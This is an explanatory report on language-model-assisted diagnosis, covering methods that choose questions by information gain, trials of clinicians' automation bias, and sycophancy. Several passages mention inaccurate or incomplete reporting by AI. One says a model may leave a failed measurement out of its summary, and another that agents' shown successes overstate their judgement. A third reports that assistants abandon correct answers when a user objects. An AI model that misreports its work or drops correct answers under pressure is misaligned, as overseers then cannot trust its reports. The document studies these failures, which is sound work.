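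The engine needed only the failure rate of each part, because it could compute the effects of each fault from the circuit's design. It also assumed that measuring the circuit does not disturb it and that a measured value stays the same, which rules out intermittent faults. Neither assumption holds for the shop, because its checkout fails only some of the time and detailed logging can slow it down.

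Nobody has a complete design for a patient or for most large software systems, so experts had to supply the probabilities. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) blame that burden for the limited use of earlier medical programs built on similar principles. A language model can now supply rough estimates on request.

Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, uses a model in this way to play 20 Questions. The model proposes possible answers, and the program discards any that contradict earlier replies and weights the rest equally. The model then proposes questions and estimates the probability of each reply for each remaining answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, then asks the question with the highest.

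The researchers tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, with a second model or a separate copy of the same one answering the questions. BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask something informative. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates and the results of changing one part of the method.

| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
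|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks whatever it thinks informative | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons in writing before asking | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, but without discarding contradicted answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Calculating the gain worked much better than asking the model to pick the best question from the same kind of list. But choosing good questions helped little when the program failed to discard possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out. Riddell and colleagues found a similar failure to revise in their cloud simulations.

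An engineer can copy the method by asking the model for a table of probabilities like the shop's, doing the calculation in a spreadsheet, and keeping her own list of the causes she has ruled out. The gains may be smaller in a real diagnosis, because 20 Questions has clear answers and its questions take no effort to ask. GPT-4o is also two years old, and a newer model may need less help with a game.

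### Questions for patients

Telling a model to ask questions doesn't ensure that it will ask useful ones. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) gave models a patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question about the case. When the models could ask a simulated patient for more information, their accuracy was 11.3% lower on average than when they answered at once. The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

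In most cases the models asked no questions. When they did, they often repeated themselves or asked for details that the patient's record didn't contain, and the resulting conversation seemed to distract them. When the researchers removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote what remained as a paragraph of facts, its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to 2.3 points above its accuracy when it answered immediately. The information had been useful, but the model had trouble using it in the form of a conversation. After a long exchange with a model, a person could likewise write out the established facts and ask for a diagnosis from those alone.

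Deciding when to ask also helped. In the best version, the model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, giving its reasons each time, and kept asking questions until the average rating was high enough. This version was 22.3% more accurate than the one that simply allowed questions, but it closed only about half the gap between answering from the initial complaint and answering from the full record.

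A more recent approach is to choose questions by information gain. In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes questions meant to refute its leading diagnosis or support a lower-ranked one, plus one question to explore something new. The program asks the question with the highest expected gain, after adjusting for how closely the diagnoses are related. Without this adjustment, a list of five kinds of pneumonia would look very uncertain, and the program might use its questions to tell them apart before ruling out a heart attack.

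In one example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A model without MedClarify's method asked mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, including two questions about a difference in pulse, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about vomiting, alcohol and fever, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

Across 469 cases with nearly all the clinical detail removed, Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, ranked the correct diagnosis first 26.9 percentage points more often with MedClarify than without follow-up questions. Plain follow-up questions achieved most of that improvement, and choosing them by information gain added only 5.7 points. With GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the method added 2.3 points on the one set of cases with a figure in the paper's text, so better models may gain less from it.

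The choice of question mattered more when one particular fact was missing. When the researchers removed only the scan results from a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, plain questions added about 1 point and MedClarify's added nearly 24. When everything is missing, almost any sensible question brings in something useful, but when one decisive result is missing, the model has to ask for that result. The simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no replies, while Wong and colleagues acknowledge that real patients are often vague or contradict themselves.

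A program also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) stops when one diagnosis passes 95%, when no remaining question has any expected gain, or after five questions. It can also decline to answer. But it gives all diagnoses equal weight at the start and removes any that conflict with a reply, so a diagnosis passes 95% only by being the last one left, a problem that the shop's D guards against.

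### Microsoft's simulated panel

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft also accounted for the price of tests. They turned 304 difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or model asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. Another model, which has the full case file, gives only the findings that each request would have revealed, and makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a US health system's price list.

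Their own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and another chooses up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses. A third, Dr. Challenger, looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. Of the other two, one questions expensive tests and the other checks the panel's work for errors. The table gives results with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and includes GPT-4o and the physicians for comparison.

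| Who diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel's clearest benefit with o3 was avoiding unnecessary tests. The version without a budget was not significantly more accurate than o3 alone, but it cost about 40% less. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone pursued an antibiotic as the cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel included poisons within the patient's reach among the possible causes, asked whether he had swallowed hand sanitiser, and confirmed it with a blood test, for a total of $795.

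Nori and colleagues read a sample of cases where the panel and the model working alone disagreed, and they credit the panel's success partly to the Dr. Challenger role. The model alone often seemed to stick with its first impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its own. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report results with the role removed, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

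The comparison with physicians is much weaker evidence. All 21 were generalists, while many of the cases would normally go to specialists. The physicians also couldn't use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, a rule meant to stop them from finding the published answers. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case and attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the models cover all 304. The 20% therefore reflects how generalists performed from memory on unusually hard cases.

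The exercise's test prices also don't account for pain, danger or a week's wait for a result. Because every patient in it is seriously ill, its scoring would not penalize a system that orders tests for healthy people and finds diseases they don't have.

### The Solution Investigator Agent

In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) test rival hypotheses outside medicine. They built the Solution Investigator Agent to diagnose electrical, hydraulic and mechanical faults by questioning the owner. In their running example, an apartment's water pump sometimes fails to start. The reported cause is a worn capacitor in the motor's starting circuit, though the pressure switch is an obvious candidate.

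The agent makes separate calls to one language model for three jobs:

1. A reasoner interviews the owner, one question at a time, and proposes a diagnosis from the conversation alone.
2. An investigator lists possible causes from the original description, including an entry for causes not yet on the list, and then works through the owner's answers in order. It can add a cause along the way, but only by quoting the answer that supports it.
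3. A challenger proposes, before the investigator considers each answer, something the owner might have seen that would count against the leading cause. For a blocked pipe, it might be that water flows normally once the pump is running.

The agent never treats a challenger's proposal as an observation unless the owner actually reports it.

The reasoner does not see the investigator's list, so their diagnoses may differ. When they do, the challenger asks a question whose answer should depend on which diagnosis is right. For the pump, it might ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum suggests that power is reaching the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely but does not prove that the capacitor is at fault. If the two agree, the challenger asks about a rival diagnosis it hasn't yet challenged. It can ask up to 20 questions. The reasoner's diagnosis stands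 unless the investigator cites evidence for a different one and that evidence passes a separate check.

After each informative answer, the agent updates the weight of every cause on the list:

new weight = (old weight × factor) / (sum of old weight × factor over all causes)

The factor reflects how well the answer fits that cause, and an answer of "I don't know" leaves the weights unchanged. The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, except that the agent never lets one cause's factor exceed twice another's. In the shop, a successful rollback would change the odds of A against B from 2:1 to 18:1 under Bayes' rule, but only to 4:1 under this limit. The limit protects against a misread answer, but it also discards most of the evidence from a decisive test. The weights have little effect on the final choice, and Marozzo and Liò describe them as rough measures of plausibility.

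They tested the agent on 100 solved cases from technical forums, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model from 2026. A grader scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, giving 100 for the right part and fault, and about 75 for the right subsystem or for the right part with the wrong fault. They also scored the best candidate each method recorded, whether or not the method chose it.

| Method | Final diagnosis | Best recorded candidate | Questions asked |
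|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 67.3 | 81.2 | 0 |
| Up to five questions | 72.3 | 83.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning with questions | 72.8 | 84.7 | 3.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts (explores many lines of reasoning) | 61.5 | 84.0 | 2.5 |
| Solution Investigator Agent | 79.2 | 89.2 | 5.2 |

The agent's final score was 10 points below that of its best candidate, so even after asking questions, it often passed over a better explanation it had already recorded. The gap does not measure how much better the agent could have done, because the best candidate is known only in hindsight and the owner's answers may not have been enough to identify it. Recording more candidates does not help without evidence for choosing among them. Tree of Thoughts recorded 21 per case, more than twice as many as the agent, and had the worst final score.

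Marozzo and Liò then removed parts of the agent one at a time.

| Part removed | Final diagnosis | Best recorded candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| Structured investigation | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| Challenges to the leading cause | 74.0 | 85.5 |
| Follow-up questions | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Final comparison of diagnoses | 76.0 | 89.2 |
| Adding new causes | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Weight updates | 78.5 | 88.5 |

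Removing the challenges lowered the score by 5.2 points, which supports using a challenger more directly than anything reported for MAI-DxO. Removing the weight updates made almost no difference. Without new causes, the best candidate scored 79.3, the same as the best one on the agent's opening list. Almost all the improvement in the agent's candidates therefore came from causes it added after receiving the owner's answers. An engineer working with a model should likewise ask for new causes after each informative result, instead of only reordering the old ones. With 100 cases, differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

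In a smaller experiment, Marozzo and Liò tested whether a mistaken user could mislead the agent. They chose ten cases and ran each one twice, once with a plausible but wrong guess about the cause added to the owner's description. With the guess added, the average score fell from 80 to 76, and the number of exactly right diagnoses fell from six to five. The agent adopted the wrong guess in two cases. It is designed to treat such a guess as another hypothesis, not as evidence, and the small drop is encouraging. But Marozzo and Liò did not run the other methods on these pairs, so the experiment can't show that the design made the agent harder to mislead.

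Most of the evaluation also took place without people. A language model played the owner, answering from the part of the forum thread that came before the solution, and a separate model call graded the diagnoses. Both used Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same model as the agent in the main experiment, so the grader might favour explanations phrased like its own. This is less of a worry because the agent kept a lead of 6 to 8 points over reasoning with questions when it ran on GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, although the grader was still Gemini. The correct answers were the solutions forum users reported, and nobody inspected the machines.

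The simulated owner could not run new tests either, and the agent asked only about things an owner might already have noticed, so the experiment covers only the choice of questions. Finding a good physical test and deciding whether it is worth the trouble may be harder.

In a separate trial, ten technically trained people used the agent on problems of their own. They rated it higher than an immediate answer for the clarity of its process (4.7 against 2.8 out of 5) but lower for saving time (3.0 against 4.8). They also trusted its solutions more, but the paper doesn't report whether those solutions were right.

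### When the model runs the tests

A model with access to the shop's systems could search the logs and roll back a server itself. The engineer would then see results from tests she hadn't chosen, and could easily miss that none of them, like the log search, separated the candidate causes. To judge a test, she needs to know what result the model predicted under each cause before it ran the test.

*MLIP Detective* (2026) describes a system that enforces this in chemistry and materials science, where an agent looks for errors in programs that predict the forces between atoms. The agent must record the failure it expects before it runs a test, because it also judges the evidence and might otherwise explain an odd result as the one it had predicted. It can reject a suspected failure or refer it to a human expert, but it cannot confirm one itself. But the agent pursues one hypothesis at a time,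 and a diagnosis also needs predictions for the rival causes.

Predictions written down before a test also show how often a model is wrong. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) examined the records of agents that adjusted the settings of programs for solving logic problems, using timestamps to distinguish predictions from explanations written afterwards. Of 471 hypotheses with an outcome label, the measurements supported 96, contradicted 113, were inconclusive for 258 and were mixed for four. A reader who saw only the agents' successful changes would have had a much better impression of their judgement.

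For the shop, the engineer could require a record like this one for every test.

| Part of the record | Entry for the rollback |
|---|---|
| Prediction, with the time written | 14:02. Errors on server 4 should fall if A is true (0.9), but not if B (0.1) or C (0.05) is |
| Action taken | 14:05. Previous release restored on server 4 only |
| Raw result | Errors per minute on every server from 13:45 to 14:15 |
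| Model's interpretation | Errors fell on server 4 and nowhere else, which supports A |
| Tests that failed or did not run | Connection count on server 4: access denied |

The raw result lets her check the interpretation. If errors fell on every server, for example, the rollback probably wasn't the reason. The failed test matters too, because a model can easily omit from its summary a measurement it could not obtain. Here, the connection count would have tested A directly. When a test changes the live system, she should also see the prediction before the model acts, since that is her last chance to refuse the test or suggest a safer one.

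## How people anchor on the model's favoured explanation

Writing down a prediction before a test helps only if the engineer then reads the result fairly, which is harder once she has seen the model's favoured explanation. If the model lists the connection theory first, she tends to compare the other explanations with that one. She may think of fewer other causes and read ambiguous evidence as support for the connection theory.

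AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns clinicians about both effects. The model may influence people more when its answer comes first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which even physicians deferred more to a model when they read its explanation first.

A longer list of causes may not help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on fault trees, which are diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. This research suggests that five named possibilities look more complete than two or three, so a reader is less likely to wonder what is missing. The shop's entry D is meant to counter that impression.

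Small misreadings of ambiguous evidence can add up to a large error. On the shop's original list, the odds of the connection theory against the slow query are 2:1. Suppose the engineer then notices three things that fit both causes equally well, such as a brief rise in open connections, which a slow query also produces by holding each connection for longer. Under Bayes' rule, the odds should stay at 2:1. But if she reads each observation as favouring the connection theory by 1.5 to 1, and treats the three as independent, the odds climb to 6.75:1. Her confidence in the connection theory over the slow query rises from 67% to 87%.

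### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far advice moves a person's estimate with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer gives the connection theory a 30% probability before she sees the model's answer. The model's estimate is 70%, and she revises hers to 60%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the model's, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and undefined if her first estimate equals the model's.

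*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in research on advice generally, people move about 30% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice. It also cites a study in which family doctors estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way toward an AI system's estimate.

A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake. If the person and the adviser make independent errors, and neither leans consistently too high or too low, the weight that gives the most accurate result on average is:

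best weight = (own typical error)² / ((own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²)

The best weight to give advice is 0.5 when the person and the adviser are equally accurate. If the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and someone who moves only 30% of the way toward the advice is underusing it. Weight of advice therefore measures influence, and whether that influence is excessive depends on how accurate each party is.

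### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues applied a version of this measure to 28 pathology specialists, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they saw the same images again, with an estimate from an AI program. The program was an image detector that counts cells, not a language model. Its estimates were badly off for about half the images. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

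| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements wrongly overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 judgements | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI made the specialists more accurate on average, but it also led them to change some correct judgements to wrong ones. To count these, the researchers used the minimum of 25% tumour cells that a sample needs for a common kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 judgements, or about 7%, a specialist was on the correct side of this cutoff without the AI but moved to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was also on the wrong side. In another 29, a specialist moved from the wrong side to the correct side when the AI's estimate was correct. The 7% understates the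 risk from a wrong estimate, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent. Their average error rose by about 8 points, but with 19 reversals in each condition and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be chance.

The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 has stronger statistical support. Rosbach and colleagues interpret it as stronger anchoring, but relying more on the AI could also have been sensible, because the specialists' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. If the AI's typical error had been 13.6 points, the same as theirs without a time limit, the best weight to give its estimate would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56 under time pressure, which matches the size of the observed rise.

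The design also makes the AI's influence look larger than it was. The reliance score ignores the direction of a change. A specialist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then said 10% would have a weight of advice of −0.5 but a reliance score of 0.25. People also rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how much estimates change without it.

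Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that does account for direction. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the specialist's first estimate 0.55. This is evidence that the AI influenced the specialists, but it isn't conclusive. Even if a specialist had ignored the AI, their second estimate would resemble the AI's because both would tend to follow the true percentage.

### The trial with planted errors

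*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports the best-known trial with a language model, which took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to conventional reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o.

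The researchers randomly gave half the physicians GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the scoring system. Participants earned one point for each plausible diagnosis among their top three, and further points for correct evidence for and against each one and for sensible next steps. The most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, and a reasonable alternative earned 9.

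| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Plain difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Accounts of the trial often quote the two overall scores next to a gap of 14 points, although the averages differ by 11.6. The 14.0 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other influences on the scores, which in trials like this typically include case difficulty and differences between physicians. Both the raw and adjusted differences show a clear loss.

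The loss on the altered cases was probably about twice as large, because the averages also include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those three, the unadjusted loss on the altered cases was about 23 points. That is serious for physicians who had just taken a course on judging such output, but far less than blind acceptance would have produced. On the same assumption, they still earned about 62% of the final-diagnosis points in the altered cases, although some of those points may reflect credit for reasonable alternatives or come from physicians who never opened the advice.

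The trial provides less evidence about how the errors lowered physicians' scores. Physicians could lose up to 18 points for a wrong final diagnosis but only one for a missing alternative, so the overall score can't show whether they thought of fewer possibilities. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

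An earlier experiment by Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan did include that comparison, though with an AI model that reads medical images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 points from their baseline, while predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised it by more than 4 points.

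### Bias or reasonable reliance

Qazi and colleagues conclude that wrong advice lowered the scores by inducing automation bias, and in their registration they treat the gap between the groups as a measure of that bias. The wrong advice clearly lowered the scores, but this doesn't establish that the physicians were biased, because a person who relies sensibly on a usually correct adviser can still lose accuracy when the adviser is wrong.

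Suppose a physician working alone correctly diagnoses 70% of a certain kind of case. In her experience the model gets 90% right, and she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, so her best policy is to follow it. If she then enters a trial in which half the advice is wrong, the same policy will give her the wrong diagnosis half the time.

| | Relies on her own diagnosis | Follows the model |
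|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, model right in 90% of cases | 70% | 90% |
| Trial, model right in 50% of cases | 70% | 50% |

She now does 20 points worse than she would have alone, and her only mistake was about the error rate, which the researchers had changed. Six cases would give her little chance to notice the change, especially if nobody told her the correct answers along the way.

The weak point of this defence is its assumption that she can't tell good advice from bad. According to the registration, the planted errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians also had the full case and an average of more than 12 minutes for each one. Sensible reliance includes checking advice when a check is easy and a mistake is dangerous. So the trial probably shows some automation bias, but the 14 points also reflect an unknown amount of reasonable trust.

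A mammography experiment shows the same ambiguity more starkly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

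| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The falls are very large, but the radiologists had just seen the system give ten correct answers in a row, which is a fair reason to trust the eleventh. Experience helped, which is consistent with either bias or reasonable trust. More experienced readers may resist bias better, or they may have better judgement and so less reason to defer.

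To separate bias from reasonable reliance, researchers would need to know each person's diagnosis before the advice and how accurate that person believed the model to be. They would also need a control group that gets no advice. They could then vary the model's real error rate and tell people what it was. Someone who relies on the model sensibly should defer much less when she knows it is wrong half the time than when she knows it is wrong a tenth of the time. If she defers about equally in both cases, she is biased. Telling some people that the same advice came from a colleague with the same record would show whether the bias is specific to machines.

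Another test, based on Bayes' rule, would detect anchoring directly. A good adviser's opinion should change how likely people think each cause is, but not how strongly they think the next piece of evidence supports each cause. Researchers could tell only one of two groups which cause the model favours, then show both groups the same ambiguous test result and ask how strongly it supports each cause. If the result is equally likely under both causes whatever the model has said, the groups should give the same answer. If the group that knows the model's favoured cause sees more support for it, that group is misreading the evidence, however accurate the model is.

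### A traffic light beside the advice

The same team in Lahore has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a traffic light to match. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on average than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

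The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three ratings came from the model that gave the advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%.

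The result is encouraging but doesn't show that the physicians became less biased, because the light showed them which recommendations were doubtful. A physician who deferred to the light as uncritically as she had deferred to ChatGPT would also have improved, provided the light was right. It may have been right unusually often, because the researchers had inserted the errors. Other models can probably spot an inserted error that doesn't fit the case more easily than a mistake a model makes naturally on a hard case, which they might well make themselves.

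The reported gain is also an average over sound and flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the cues lowered scores when ChatGPT was right. Suppose they raised scores by 20 points on the flawed cases but lowered them by 4.8 points on the sound ones, by making physicians doubt good advice. With equal numbers of each, the average gain would be the observed 7.6 points. In ordinary use, with one recommendation in ten wrong, the same effects would lower the average score by 2.3 points. If the cues instead had no effect on the sound cases, the observed average would imply a gain of 15.2 points on the flawed ones, and the cues would raise the average score in ordinary use by about 1.5 points. A trial that reported the two kinds of case separately could distinguish these possibilities.

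An engineer could similarly ask a second model to rate the first one's diagnosis. She would have to log whether low ratings predicted wrong diagnoses in her own incidents, because results from medical cases with planted errors are poor evidence that they would.

### Reminders of responsibility

Another approach is to remind people of who will be held responsible for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, analysed 96 physicians in China who each diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then saw advice from GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it.

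Three of the four groups read a statement on how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. One statement gave physicians full responsibility and another split it equally. In the third group's version, which Liu and Wu call dynamic, reminders about responsibility appeared when the physician and the model disagreed.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
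|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians they were fully responsible made almost no difference, although with 24 people in each group the trial could have missed an effect of several points. Sharing responsibility equally made the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy much wider. Their accuracy also fell, though that could be chance. Liu and Wu suggest people may take less care when someone else shares the blame, but they didn't measure whether the physicians felt less responsible.

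The reminders shown at disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points, the largest gain of any countermeasure in these trials that leaves the advice unchanged. Liu and Wu present this as a possible defence against automation bias. But another explanation is possible, because they don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was right in most disagreements, which is plausible for questions from a licensing exam, the reminders may have helped mainly by leading physicians to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. Physicians in this group did agree with the model and change their diagnoses more often than those who saw no statement. If so, the reminders do no harm when the model is right, but nobody yet knows whether they protect physicians when it is wrong.

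The equal-responsibility group complicates both explanations. Those physicians revised their diagnoses about as often as the group with reminders, but their final diagnoses were 22 points less accurate. The two groups must have differed in which diagnoses they changed or what they changed them to, and we can't tell why without knowing how accurate the advice was.

A reminder that appears only when the physician and the model disagree won't prompt her to look again when both make the same mistake. Frequent reminders may also lose their effect, as Liu and Wu acknowledge, and ten cases in one sitting are too few to show whether this happens.

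### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed removing the recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the program supplies the evidence for and against each one. For the shop, the program would show that the failures began after the release, which supports the connection theory, and that the monitoring screen shows free connections, which counts against it. It would do the same for the slow query and the payment provider, and the engineer would decide.

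Spitzer and colleagues tested this idea in part, with cautionary results. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short argument for or against each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

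| Format | Gain over working alone | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list with arguments | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The list seems to have done worst, as radiologists who saw it gave GPT-4's first choice as their own answer more often than in the other conditions when it was wrong, and somewhat less often when it was right. Spitzer and colleagues think that the step-by-step reasoning let radiologists find the flaw in a bad diagnosis, while the list limited them to its five options.

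GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison between formats mixes the quality of the advice with its presentation. The extra mistakes may also have been more convincing. Since the radiologists didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the model's, anyone who would have made the same mistake alone counts as having followed it.

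Spitzer and colleagues also compared the groups on just the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, the list group was correct 96% of the time, the step-by-step group 94%, the single-diagnosis group 90% and the control group 78%. This comparison excludes the cases where the formats gave different advice, in which the choice of format could have mattered most, but it gives no sign that a list is worse when the advice is equally good.

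Unlike Miller's proposal, this list still gave the radiologists an anchor, because GPT-4 ranked the five diagnoses and, in the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, labelled the first one the best fit. An engineer can avoid this by telling the model not to rank the causes, and by adding causes of her own before she asks for the evidence. The model could still favour one cause through its selection of evidence, for example by listing four facts for the connection theory and one for the slow query. Asking for the strongest fact for and against each cause would limit this. Explanations alone may not be enough to expose bad advice. In Jabbour's experiment, they reduced the harm from the biased model only from about 11 points to 9.

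Withholding the recommendation does the most harm when the model is right. A physician who is right 70% of the time alone, working with a model that is right 90% of the time, could lose up to 20 points of accuracy if she never learns its answer, unless the evidence it supplies makes up the difference. If the model were right half the time, she would do better without its answer. Without the recommendation, she also has to spend time weighing evidence on every case, including the easy ones. An engineer may not have that time during an outage, and a quick, reversible fix based on the model's first guess may be the better choice even if she suspects she is anchoring on it.

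## How models take up the user's suspected cause

An engineer can also anchor the model. People often report a fault with their own theory of the cause, as in "checkout is failing for some customers, and I think it's the database". The theory can change how the model ranks possible causes and interprets the logs, even though it adds no symptoms.

### Why a suggestion changes the answer

The engineer's theory becomes part of the text that the model continues when it answers. In the model's training text, people who blame a database are probably right fairly often, and the discussion that follows is usually about databases. A model can therefore learn to favor a stated theory just by learning to predict text.

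Later training can add to this. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then, usually, on people's preferences between answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after these stages. It tested 13 versions of fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added sentence naming one of the answers.

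Even models trained only to predict text shifted toward the suggested answer, and they shifted further when a professor endorsed it than when a stranger who was usually wrong did. But much of the effect came from mentioning the answer at all, since a sentence saying only that it was one of the options produced at least half the shift that a professor's endorsement did.

The assistants' tendency to give way to an objection came mostly from the later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the assistants dropped correct answers more often than the text predictors, which mostly kept theirs. In one family of models, this tendency was strongest after training on example conversations, and preference training then reduced it, so preferences can't be the whole explanation. Assistants also gave way more often when the user made a suggestion after they had answered.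 They switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one on 12% to 52% of questions when the suggestion came with the question, but on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer.

A suggestion can move a model toward a theory without changing its first choice. On the shop's original list, the odds of the connection theory against the payment provider are 3.3:1, so a suggestion that multiplies the provider's relative odds by four makes it the first choice. If the odds had started at 20:1, the same suggestion would have cut them to 5:1 without changing the order. Yao and colleagues found that the later training widens such leads, so an assistant can look steadier than a text predictor even when a suggestion changes its odds by the same factor. The engineer will notice the effect only if she compares the model's probabilities with and without her theory.

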